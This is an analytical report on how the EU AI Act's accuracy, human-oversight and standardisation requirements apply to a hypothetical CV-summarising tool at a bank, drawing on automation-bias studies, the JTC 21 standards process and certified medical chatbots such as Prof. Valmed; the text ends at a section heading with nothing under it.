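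Checking also takes time. If a summary contains 20 statements and each takes half a minute to compare with the CV, 10,000 summaries take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. If reviewers catch half the errors, they find one roughly every 17 hours. A bank that paid for all this checking would save little by using the tool, so in practice recruiters will check some summaries and trust the rest.

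Checking the applicants near the cut-off would make sense, because a mistake there is most likely to change the outcome. If they make up a fifth of all applicants and have the usual error rate, the reviewer finds 20 errors in about 330 hours. The other 180 errors stay in the files, including any that pushed a strong applicant too far down the list to be checked.

### Do people catch the errors?

The 50% in this example was an assumption. Research on automation bias began long before language models, in fields such as aviation and medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance by how people allocate attention. On that account, a recruiter who has seen fifty correct summaries reads the fifty-first less closely, without having decided to trust it.

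In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters algorithmic recommendations of differing quality while they screened job applications. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less time and effort than those with the worse one, and their own assessments were less accurate. This is the accuracy paradox that Li and colleagues describe. The recruiters were doing the job that the CV tool is for, though their algorithm gave recommendations and didn't write summaries.

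The clearest test with a language model comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

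The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the whole difference came from the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those. The physicians didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

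Twenty hours of training, far more than most recruiters will get, did not fully protect these physicians from flawed AI advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Half the trial's cases contained an error, whereas the CV tool would have errors in one in fifty. Frequent errors might have made the physicians more cautious, in which case the trial understates the problem for a tool that is nearly always right.

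In a large trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without help from an image-analysis model. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, or 2.3%, which is much closer to the CV tool's error rate. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 cases, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

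Twelve is only a tenth of 120, but the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other nine tenths, because some may have been wrong without the model as well. Still, this result is much more encouraging than the trial by Qazi and colleagues. One likely reason is that a pathologist's job is to examine the tissue, whatever the model displays, while a recruiter with a summary may never open the CV. Another may be that the model gave predictions rather than paragraphs of fluent explanation.

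People also override correct advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes recent randomised trials in which physicians using a language model often did better than those using conventional resources, but not reliably better than the model alone. In one trial, the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer.

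These results come from diagnosis, where the reviewer has to know the answer. Checking a CV summary is easier because the answer is in the CV. A careful recruiter with the CV open should catch well over half the errors, but the medical trials can't show how often recruiters would open it.

### Source links, warnings and second readers

The obvious remedy is to link each statement to the line of the CV that supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed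 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The average hides a weakness. In 48 decisions the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and in 31 of these (65%) the physician stuck to the right answer. The outcome depended heavily on the sources:

| The physician's view of the sources | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Adopted the model's answer when it was right and the physician was wrong |
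|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

So a link that seems to support a false statement may be worse than no link. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Harder questions could have both produced more convincing passages and made physicians less confident. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources.

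For the CV tool, links should work well for dates and degrees, which a recruiter can check at a glance. They are riskier for judgements. A recruiter who reads that an applicant "led a team of five", clicks the link and finds "coordinated five colleagues" may feel she has checked the claim. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject, and require an explicit check before the user revises a decision.

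Adding explanations has had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the harm.

Telling users when a model is uncertain seems to help somewhat. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. This method only works if the tool expresses doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong, and a tool that gave a wrong date confidently would display no warning.

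Slowing people down can also help them catch errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people wait for the advice, ask for it or decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a company that has to sell its tool to recruiters. The study used a simulated AI and a task about the nutritional content of meals.

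Deciding first is hard to combine with the CV tool anyway, because a recruiter has to read the CV to form her own view of an applicant before she sees the summary.

Adding a second reader would double the cost. If each reader independently catches half the errors, 50 of the 200 remain. But if the same plausible links fool both readers, up to 100 remain. Wrong corrections can also double. Requiring both readers to agree on each change would prevent that, but fewer real errors would be corrected.

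### Does an oversight duty do more harm than good?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people can't do what the policies require, so the policies give false security. They make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the official who failed to notice a mistake. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting.

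The worry applies to the CV tool even though the bank is a private company. The software company can say that recruiters make the final decision, and the bank can say that it trained them. If the tool invents a gap in an applicant's employment and the applicant loses an interview because of it, the recruiter who had four minutes for the file looks at fault. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

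Defenders of oversight can reply that these are design failures. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human needs "a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. The pathology trial offers some support, since experts who looked at the evidence themselves seldom adopted the model's errors. The Act also requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, so a bank that gives them no time to open the CVs arguably breaches Article 26.

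Both sides can accept most of the experiments. Oversight catches some errors, and how many depends on the task, the display and the time available. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the strongest part of the argument. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they do.

The catch rate isn't difficult to measure. The software company or the bank could put false statements into summaries of old or fictional applications and count how many the recruiters catch, much as Qazi and colleagues did. If recruiters catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% lower bound for the catch rate is about 41%. At that lower bound, 118 of the 200 errors would remain. The test should also include correct summaries, to count how often recruiters wrongly change them.

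But a realistic test takes a lot of work, because planting 100 errors at the tool's real rate of 2% requires 5,000 summaries. Using a higher error rate reduces the work but probably makes recruiters look more vigilant than they are.

### May the provider count the errors that reviewers catch?

The Act's wording weighs against the software company declaring an error rate of 1% if its tool makes an error in 2% of summaries and recruiters catch half. Article 15(1) requires the *system* to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the recruiter is not part of the system. Under Article 14(2), oversight deals in particular with risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", and accuracy is one of those requirements. The company also does not control how many errors recruiters catch, since the bank decides how to organise its staff.

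The company has a better argument about what level of accuracy is appropriate, because that depends on the intended purpose. A tool that only drafts summaries for a person to check might need less accuracy than one whose summaries replace the CV. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar distinction for melanoma software. But the argument holds only if recruiters check the summaries against the CVs, and the company can hardly rely on that if it advertises the tool as a way to avoid reading them.

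The errors that reviewers are expected to catch fit more naturally into the risk management that Article 9 requires, where the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Oversight is one of the measures that reduce that risk. To count its effect, the company would need a measured catch rate, preferably the lower bound, and should subtract the errors that reviewers introduce.

No court has decided the point, because the duties don't start until December 2027. The company's safest course is to put two figures in its file, one for the tool alone and one for the tool with a reviewer who has a stated amount of time per summary. Only the first belongs in the instructions as the tool's accuracy. If the bank later cuts the review time from ten minutes to two, only the first figure will still be right.

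## Will harmonised standards say how accurate is accurate enough?

Even if the software company has measured its error rate well, it still has to decide whether 2% is low enough. In many regulated industries, a manufacturer would look up the limit in a standard. As of early December 2026, the AI Act has no standard on accuracy, and DIN, the German standards body, lists only a project without a draft. Drafts on related subjects suggest that the standard will set out how to choose and justify a limit but won't include the number.

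### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, called JTC 21. According to the European Commission, its experts come from industry, society and academia, and join through their national standards bodies. A harmonised standard goes through six stages:

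1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover. For the AI Act it requested standards on ten subjects, and it listed accuracy and robustness separately.
2. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft. Members comment on it, the editor responds, and members can ask the group to reconsider a response.
3. The Commission assesses whether the draft could qualify as a harmonised standard.
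4. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and send comments. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text, unless the enquiry went well enough to skip it.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission reviews it again and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

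Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so a provider can see which duties the presumption of conformity covers. If a provider has followed the standard, an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system doesn't conform. The European Commission can choose to cite only part of a standard, because the presumption attaches to standards "or parts thereof", in the words of its request.

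Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, has completed all six stages. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too small a share of the population, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in London to settle the disputed ones. The draft then passed the formal vote, which closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026.

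### Where the standards stand

The table shows the stage each requested subject had reached by early December 2026. Its sources are Digital Policy Alert, the registers of several standards bodies, including DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg published in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

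| Subject | Standard | Latest stage | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Yes, 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026, at enquiry | No |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry from 28 May 2026 | No |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, which DIN dates January 2027 | No |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | No |
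| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project registered 4 August 2026 | No |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project registered 4 August 2026 | No |
| Data and bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In preparation in July 2026 | No |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In preparation in July 2026 | No |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In preparation in July 2026 | No |

The conformity assessment standard is meant to cover the procedures in Article 43. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the committee still expected the standard to enter enquiry by February 2026. The Commission blamed the delays across the programme largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

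For the CV tool, the one cited standard helps the company check its own quality management system, but it doesn't cover the accuracy requirement.

Some suppliers will offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI in an organisation. CEN and CENELEC also planned to adopt this standard, but ETUC notes that it is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act. The Commission considers its goals and definitions different from those of the Act's quality management system. A bank can learn something from the certificate about how the supplier runs its business, but the certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

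### What happened to the accuracy standard

JTC 21 first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten subjects. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts from an EU-supported standards programme, lists the five as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee then split the framework in two. Part 2, prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness, and DIN gives its starting date as 15 May 2025.

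The joint draft came fairly close to being published for comment. The working group dealt with the last requests for reconsideration on 28 and 30 January 2026, and the committee expected to open the enquiry on 11 February. ETUC reported that month that the final version was about to go to the Commission.

The numbering then changed. On 11 March the Serbian standards institute registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)), which had both been in Part 1. By July, Luxembourg's data sheet listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. The sheet no longer included accuracy and robustness among its major standards under development. On 4 August DIN registered new projects for both, with accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. DIN lists no draft for either.

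DIN still offers Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but DIN's description of it covers transparency, and StandICT.eu also lists Part 2 as the transparency standard. A company that orders the January 2027 draft to find out how accurate its product must be will probably receive a document about transparency.

The registers record these changes but not the reasons for them. The Commission's assessment is one plausible cause, since the joint draft was due to go to the Commission and never reached enquiry in that form. The Commission had already found that the cybersecurity draft needed improvements before it could qualify, and a comprehensive rewrite began. But the committee may just have wanted one document per subject, which would match the Commission's request.

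### Can it be ready by December 2027?

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for the CV tool begin. That is very unlikely, because the project has no listed draft.

The process could be faster if the enquiry goes well, the national bodies skip the formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard the day the enquiry closes. With a 12-week enquiry and the same 94 days between adoption and citation as for EN 18286, the draft could then enter enquiry as late as 7 June 2027. The joint draft took about eight months to reach a final working-group version, and the new project can presumably reuse much of that text. So the standard could arrive in time, but only if almost nothing goes wrong.

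The logging standard is a less hopeful comparison. It entered enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027, a year later, with citation to follow after that. The company should plan to make its first declaration without an accuracy standard.

### What the drafts require

JTC 21's unfinished drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check what the accuracy standard will contain. According to the scope published on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard, Part 4, will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" and is not specific to any sector. Because it has to suit CV tools, exam-marking software and border-control systems, it is unlikely to set a single maximum error rate.

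The risk management draft is the best available evidence of how the committee deals with limits. According to its public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate processes for judging individual risks and the overall remaining risk. It also requires a test plan, test reports and a review, and an annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria.

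Under this draft, the software company might decide before testing that the 95% upper bound on the share of summaries containing a false statement must stay below 3%, with a much lower limit for invented dismissals. It would record its reasons, run the test and compare the results with the limits. Another company could follow the same steps and accept 10%. The word "objective" should rule out a limit unsupported by evidence, and the provider must consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, but two companies could present different evidence and both comply.

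EN 18286 also concerns procedures. The public sample of the 2025 draft, on iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* page, has clauses on verification and validation, suppliers, changes to systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. It describes quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company looking for an accuracy limit has to go back to Article 15.

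The logging draft is more specific. The provider has to answer questions about the harm the system could cause, and some answers trigger fixed duties. For instance, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. If losing a job opportunity counts as irreversible, the software company might have to keep the CV tool's logs much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

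An accuracy standard could use the same structure, requiring a larger test where an error is hard to reverse, a separate limit for severe errors, and an upper confidence bound in place of the observed rate. These rules would not specify how many false summaries are acceptable, but they would stop the company from declaring a low error rate from a test of thirty CVs. The standard could go further, because the Commission also requested, where justified, ways to measure accuracy against defined levels for certain kinds of system.

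### International work on testing language systems

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a separate set of projects, four of which are relevant to generated text or to the statistics of error rates.

| Project | Subject | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Methods for evaluating systems that process language | Approved with comments by February, still in development in July |
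| ISO/IEC 25590 | Guidance on the quality of generative AI output | In development in July |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Statistical assessment of an AI system's reliability | Working draft in May |
| ISO/IEC 26582 | Conformity assessment of an AI system's functional correctness | Proposal, with a ballot until 29 April |

ISO/IEC 23282 is the closest to what the software company needs. ETUC describes it as a standard for measuring the quality of a language system's results to judge whether the system suits its function. It explains how to choose, apply and interpret evaluation methods, and sets requirements for using metrics and for the technical resources behind an evaluation. It could help the company and the bank agree on how to test a summary. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23281, describes the tasks language systems perform, which would help the company decide whether its tool summarises, extracts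 facts or does both.

These descriptions cover how to measure and don't mention a passing score. The same is true of prEN 18281, JTC 21's draft on computer vision. Voting on that draft closed on 18 May 2026, according to ISS (2026).

ISO/IEC 25590 will be guidance, so a company could probably ignore it without breaching anything. ISO/IEC TS 25570 may be more useful. ISS's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* page describes it as covering reliability metrics and a procedure for assessing reliability "from a statistical perspective". If it includes upper confidence bounds and sample sizes, it could standardise calculations that the company must now choose itself.

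None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity on its own. CEN and CENELEC would first have to adopt a document as a European standard, or refer to it in one, and the Commission would then have to cite that standard.

### Should a standard contain a number?

A single error limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense. If it allowed one faulty output in fifty, the CV tool could just meet it, but so could a system that sends one emergency call in fifty to the wrong service. A limit strict enough for emergency calls might keep every CV summariser off the market, including those that make fewer mistakes than recruiters.

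A deeper objection is that setting a limit means judging whose harm is tolerable, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how such judgements enter into choosing and balancing metrics, selecting test data and setting the threshold. In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions themselves, because standard-setting is a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public.

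They found that one major standards body had historically avoided this by recording existing consensus. They think doing the same for the AI Act would create a false sense of safety and leave the unresolved questions to developers and users. They propose that standards instead require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people close to each use can decide what is acceptable there.

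This proposal would help the bank, which could compare two CV tools tested in the same way. It would help applicants less, because they don't choose the tool and a published error rate gives them no say in whether the bank accepts that rate. Someone else sets the limit for them either way. If the standard has no number, the tool's provider sets it, and the provider has less democratic authority than JTC 21 and a commercial interest in the answer. The legitimacy objection is therefore a good reason for a standards committee not to set the limit alone, but it does little to justify leaving the decision to the provider.

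### Limits for a single task

EU law already sets numerical accuracy limits for some narrow tasks, including certain high-risk laboratory tests covered by Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107. A first-line HIV test, for example, must give the correct negative result for at least 99.5% of samples from a minimum of 5,000 blood donors. Every manufacturer has to meet the same figure, so assessors don't have to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

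Regulators can set minimum accuracy figures for HIV tests because laboratories agree on how to establish whether a sample is positive, the test has one purpose, and the consequences of each kind of error are known. Some high-risk AI tasks come close to meeting these conditions. For example, two readers can usually agree on whether a CV contains a degree. A rule for CV summaries could therefore require a sample of at least 3,000 CVs from several employers, an upper bound of 1% on the share of summaries that contain an invented qualification, and separate results for scanned documents.

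Ranking is harder, because experienced recruiters disagree about who the best applicant is. Requiring a minimum level of agreement with recruiters would also favour tools that copy their prejudices. The standard could prescribe which comparisons a provider must report for rankings, but a pass mark would be hard to defend.

Task limits also have practical drawbacks. Annex III covers eight areas with many tasks in each, and the committee is already short of experts. Someone would have to maintain test documents that developers haven't seen, or models would learn the answers. The limits would also need regular revision, as the laboratory rules do. A limit that only good tools can meet in 2027 may be easy for all of them by 2029, and a provider that has reached it has less reason to improve.

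The most workable approach is for the accuracy standard to specify one method for everyone, and for a public authority to set limits for a few tasks in which errors are easy to verify and harmful to the people affected. In Levy and Perl's proposal for statistical certificates, an authority similarly publishes the acceptable failure rate. CV summaries would be a reasonable early candidate for such a limit.

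### Who writes the rules?

The unelected members of JTC 21 write documents with legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the committee's members represented companies or consultancies. It also complained to the European Ombudsman about how the European Commission oversees standard-setting. According to the Commission's reply, the group is concerned with the transparency and inclusiveness of the process.

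In a letter replying to the Commission's detailed response of 12 February 2026, the European Ombudsman credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work, what its officials do in JTC 21 and how it has tried to include more groups, but added that "important issues remain to be addressed".

Companies have good reason to take part, since they know the technology and will have to apply the standards. The concern is that their experts can spend far more time on the work than a trade union or consumer group can. For the CV tool, an applicant's interest in a strict limit competes with the interests of every company that sells such tools. The committee does include some counterweights. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including ETUC, the consumer body ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. They can comment on drafts, but only the national bodies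 vote. ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Outsiders also have trouble getting access to the texts. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission had to disclose the ones requested in that case because of an overriding public interest. The ruling doesn't make drafts free, and DIN sold the human oversight draft from €105.20 while the German enquiry was open.

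In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC sped up the process in ways that critics say made it less open. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments from the enquiry going into the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

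A small group of already active people will probably have the same imbalances as the committee. Postponing comments could also hurt the people with the least influence. If a trade union pointed out during the enquiry that the accuracy standard ignored omissions from CV summaries, the first version could still take effect uncorrected, and providers could rely on it for years.

CEN and CENELEC defend the decision in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, calling the measures an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand. The working groups still see each draft and can make final comments, and the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication.

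So far, the record supports the defence on openness more than on speed. When the quality management draft failed its enquiry, the committee had to address the comments and hold a formal vote, so the main safeguard worked. But one cited standard in the last quarter of 2026 falls far short of the target. The process will face a harder test when a draft passes its enquiry with serious objections unresolved.

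### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered something that departs from the request or doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

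For accuracy, the missed deadlines of 2025 appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is open to argument while Part 4 is under way, since its supporters can say that a citation in late 2027 or 2028 is reasonable. The case for common specifications will be stronger if no draft has reached enquiry by mid-2027.

Common specifications create a presumption of conformity, as a cited standard does, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If they contained a 1% limit for CV summaries, the software company could hardly defend 2% by describing its careful procedures. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

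This route would also answer part of the legitimacy objection. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and member state representatives vote on the text. Unlike the experts in JTC 21, these representatives are accountable to elected governments. But the Commission would need the same scarce technical knowledge, and a hurried specification could write a bad metric into law. It would do best to start with one or two tasks.

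### What the company can do without a standard

Without a cited standard, the software company can still sell the CV tool, but if an authority disputes the tool's accuracy, the burden of proof stays with the company.

The company can already follow EN 18286 for its procedures and use the risk management draft as a template for its limits. The draft may change without notice, and following it creates no presumption of conformity, but an inspector will probably find a file with that structure easier to accept than an improvised one. The company can also respond to the enquiry on the accuracy draft through its national standards body, as can the bank and its applicants.

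The company also needs to give a reason for the limit that an outsider can check. Suppose it has experienced recruiters summarise 500 CVs and finds a false statement in 4% of their summaries. It then requires the upper bound on the tool's error rate to be below 3%, because the tool's mistakes may repeat across employers. With 20 errors in 1,000 summaries, the upper bound is 2.9%, and the tool passes.

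The same file would be much less convincing if the company had chosen the 3% limit after seeing the 2.9% result. Making a dated record of the limit before the test takes little effort, and it is almost impossible to reconstruct one honestly afterwards.

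## What does an assessment look like in practice, and does it survive a change of model?

No provider has yet taken a product through the Act's high-risk assessment, because the duties don't begin until December 2027. The closest precedents are notified bodies' assessments of medical products built on language models, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and Spain's trial of the Act's requirements with twelve AI systems.

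### A certified chatbot for doctors

Prof. Valmed is a subscription chatbot that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. In April 2025 VDE, a German technology association that had helped with the approval, announced that a notified body had certified it as a class IIb medical device (*Medical co-pilot*, 2025). Ventilators and infusion pumps are typical of that class, according to heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software that informs medical decisions is normally class IIa, but class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health. Both classes require assessment by a notified body, so AI products in either will count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025).

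VDE's health experts helped the company build its quality management system and technical documentation. A testing centre that VDE had founded with the state of Hesse developed and tested the software. The press release doesn't name the notified body or give an accuracy figure. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues found in *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology* (2026) that the methods and results of the certification tests were not public either. This is partly because EU law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

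Missing evidence is common in the United States too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the US regulator had approved by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study, and another 44% had studies that were not public.

The limits on Prof. Valmed's output are easier to find. The tool searches a curated database of medical sources and shows references with its answers. iatroX, a competitor, paraphrases the instructions for use in its blog post *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*. Only people with medical training may use the tool, and they may not rely on it alone for a diagnosis or treatment. The instructions also warn that the answers draw on a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations differ between countries. The terms of use add that the output may contain errors or omissions.

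### How accurate is the certified product?

Kirschner and colleagues, neurologists in Düsseldorf, tested the free trial version of Prof. Valmed in June 2025. They asked it 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each, and used the most frequent grade for each question. It answered 99 questions correctly (76.2%), 19 inaccurately (14.6%) and nine wrongly (6.9%). It refused to answer the other three, all on diagnosing brain death. None of the other models refused these. The researchers think the refusals may be a deliberate safety measure.

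On the same questions, Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of 16 other models or configurations, but significantly worse than a general reasoning model restricted to two neurology websites. The questions were already public, so Prof. Valmed may have benefited from seeing them before.

*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a test on 60 case descriptions of rare rheumatic diseases. Prof. Valmed put the exact diagnosis first in 23.3% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7%, and OpenEvidence, a free medical search tool, in 35.0%. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant. Prof. Valmed also often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case.

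The results don't prove that the notified body made a mistake. A reference tool for trained doctors may be useful at 76%, and outsiders can't tell what level the notified body accepted. But a hospital that took the CE mark as a sign of unusual accuracy would be wrong. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the mark shows regulatory conformity "rather than inherent performance advantage".

Other certified products have narrower tasks. Tandem Health sells a coding assistant that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes after a consultation, and the clinician picks the right ones. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* reports a review by a notified body, again without naming it or giving accuracy figures. In the United States, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which talks to patients but only helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin (HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts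 First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026)). An assessor can list most of the ways a code or an insulin dose can be wrong, but this is much harder for free text on any medical question.

### Spain's rehearsal

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new rules under an authority's supervision. Spain chose twelve high-risk systems for the EU's first AI sandbox, in areas including essential services, biometrics and employment (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025). The participants received training and advice, adapted their systems and then had them checked for compliance with the Act. Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026 (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox*,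 2026).

The ministry's announcement contains no accuracy results for any system. The check may also have been less rigorous than it sounds, since the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, describes the sandbox as a "theoretical" test environment focused on training and advice. The sandbox's main public product is a set of non-binding guides, including one on accuracy, which AESIA (2025) wrote with the participants and outside experts.

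Under the accuracy guide, the provider chooses the metrics and the required level, and justifies both by the system's purpose and risks. The guide's chapters on meeting the requirements contain no minimum score. They recommend practices such as keeping test data strictly separate from training data, reporting uncertainty with each output, and giving the deployer a display of accuracy over time. If the system can't maintain its minimum accuracy, it should alert a person.

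One of the guide's examples is close to the CV tool. A company sells a system that ranks employees for promotion and measures its accuracy by discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = sum of (relevance of the person in position i) / log₂(i + 1)

A suitable employee with a relevance of 1 adds 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, so the score is higher when the most suitable people are at the top of the list. Like other ranking metrics, it doesn't measure whether the system's statements about those people are true.

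The guide is also a poor fit for current language models. Its baselines for comparison include LSTM, BERT and the first three GPT models, all of which were years out of date when AESIA published it in December 2025. AESIA plans to update the guide.

### What carries over to a recruitment tool

The software company can borrow several limits from the medical products. It can restrict the tool to facts in the CV, have it refuse certain questions, and tell recruiters not to reject anyone based on a summary alone. It can use the Spanish guide as a template for its file.

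Unlike Prof. Valmed, the CV tool has no outside assessor, because the company does its own assessment. Independent researchers may not be able to test it either. The Düsseldorf neurologists could test Prof. Valmed because anyone could sign up for a trial and because published guidelines supplied the right answers. For a recruitment tool sold only to employers, researchers have no public access and no public test documents, so the bank may be the only outsider able to check it. If the bank has enough bargaining power, it could insist on a test on its own past job applications before buying.

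### The developer retires the tested version

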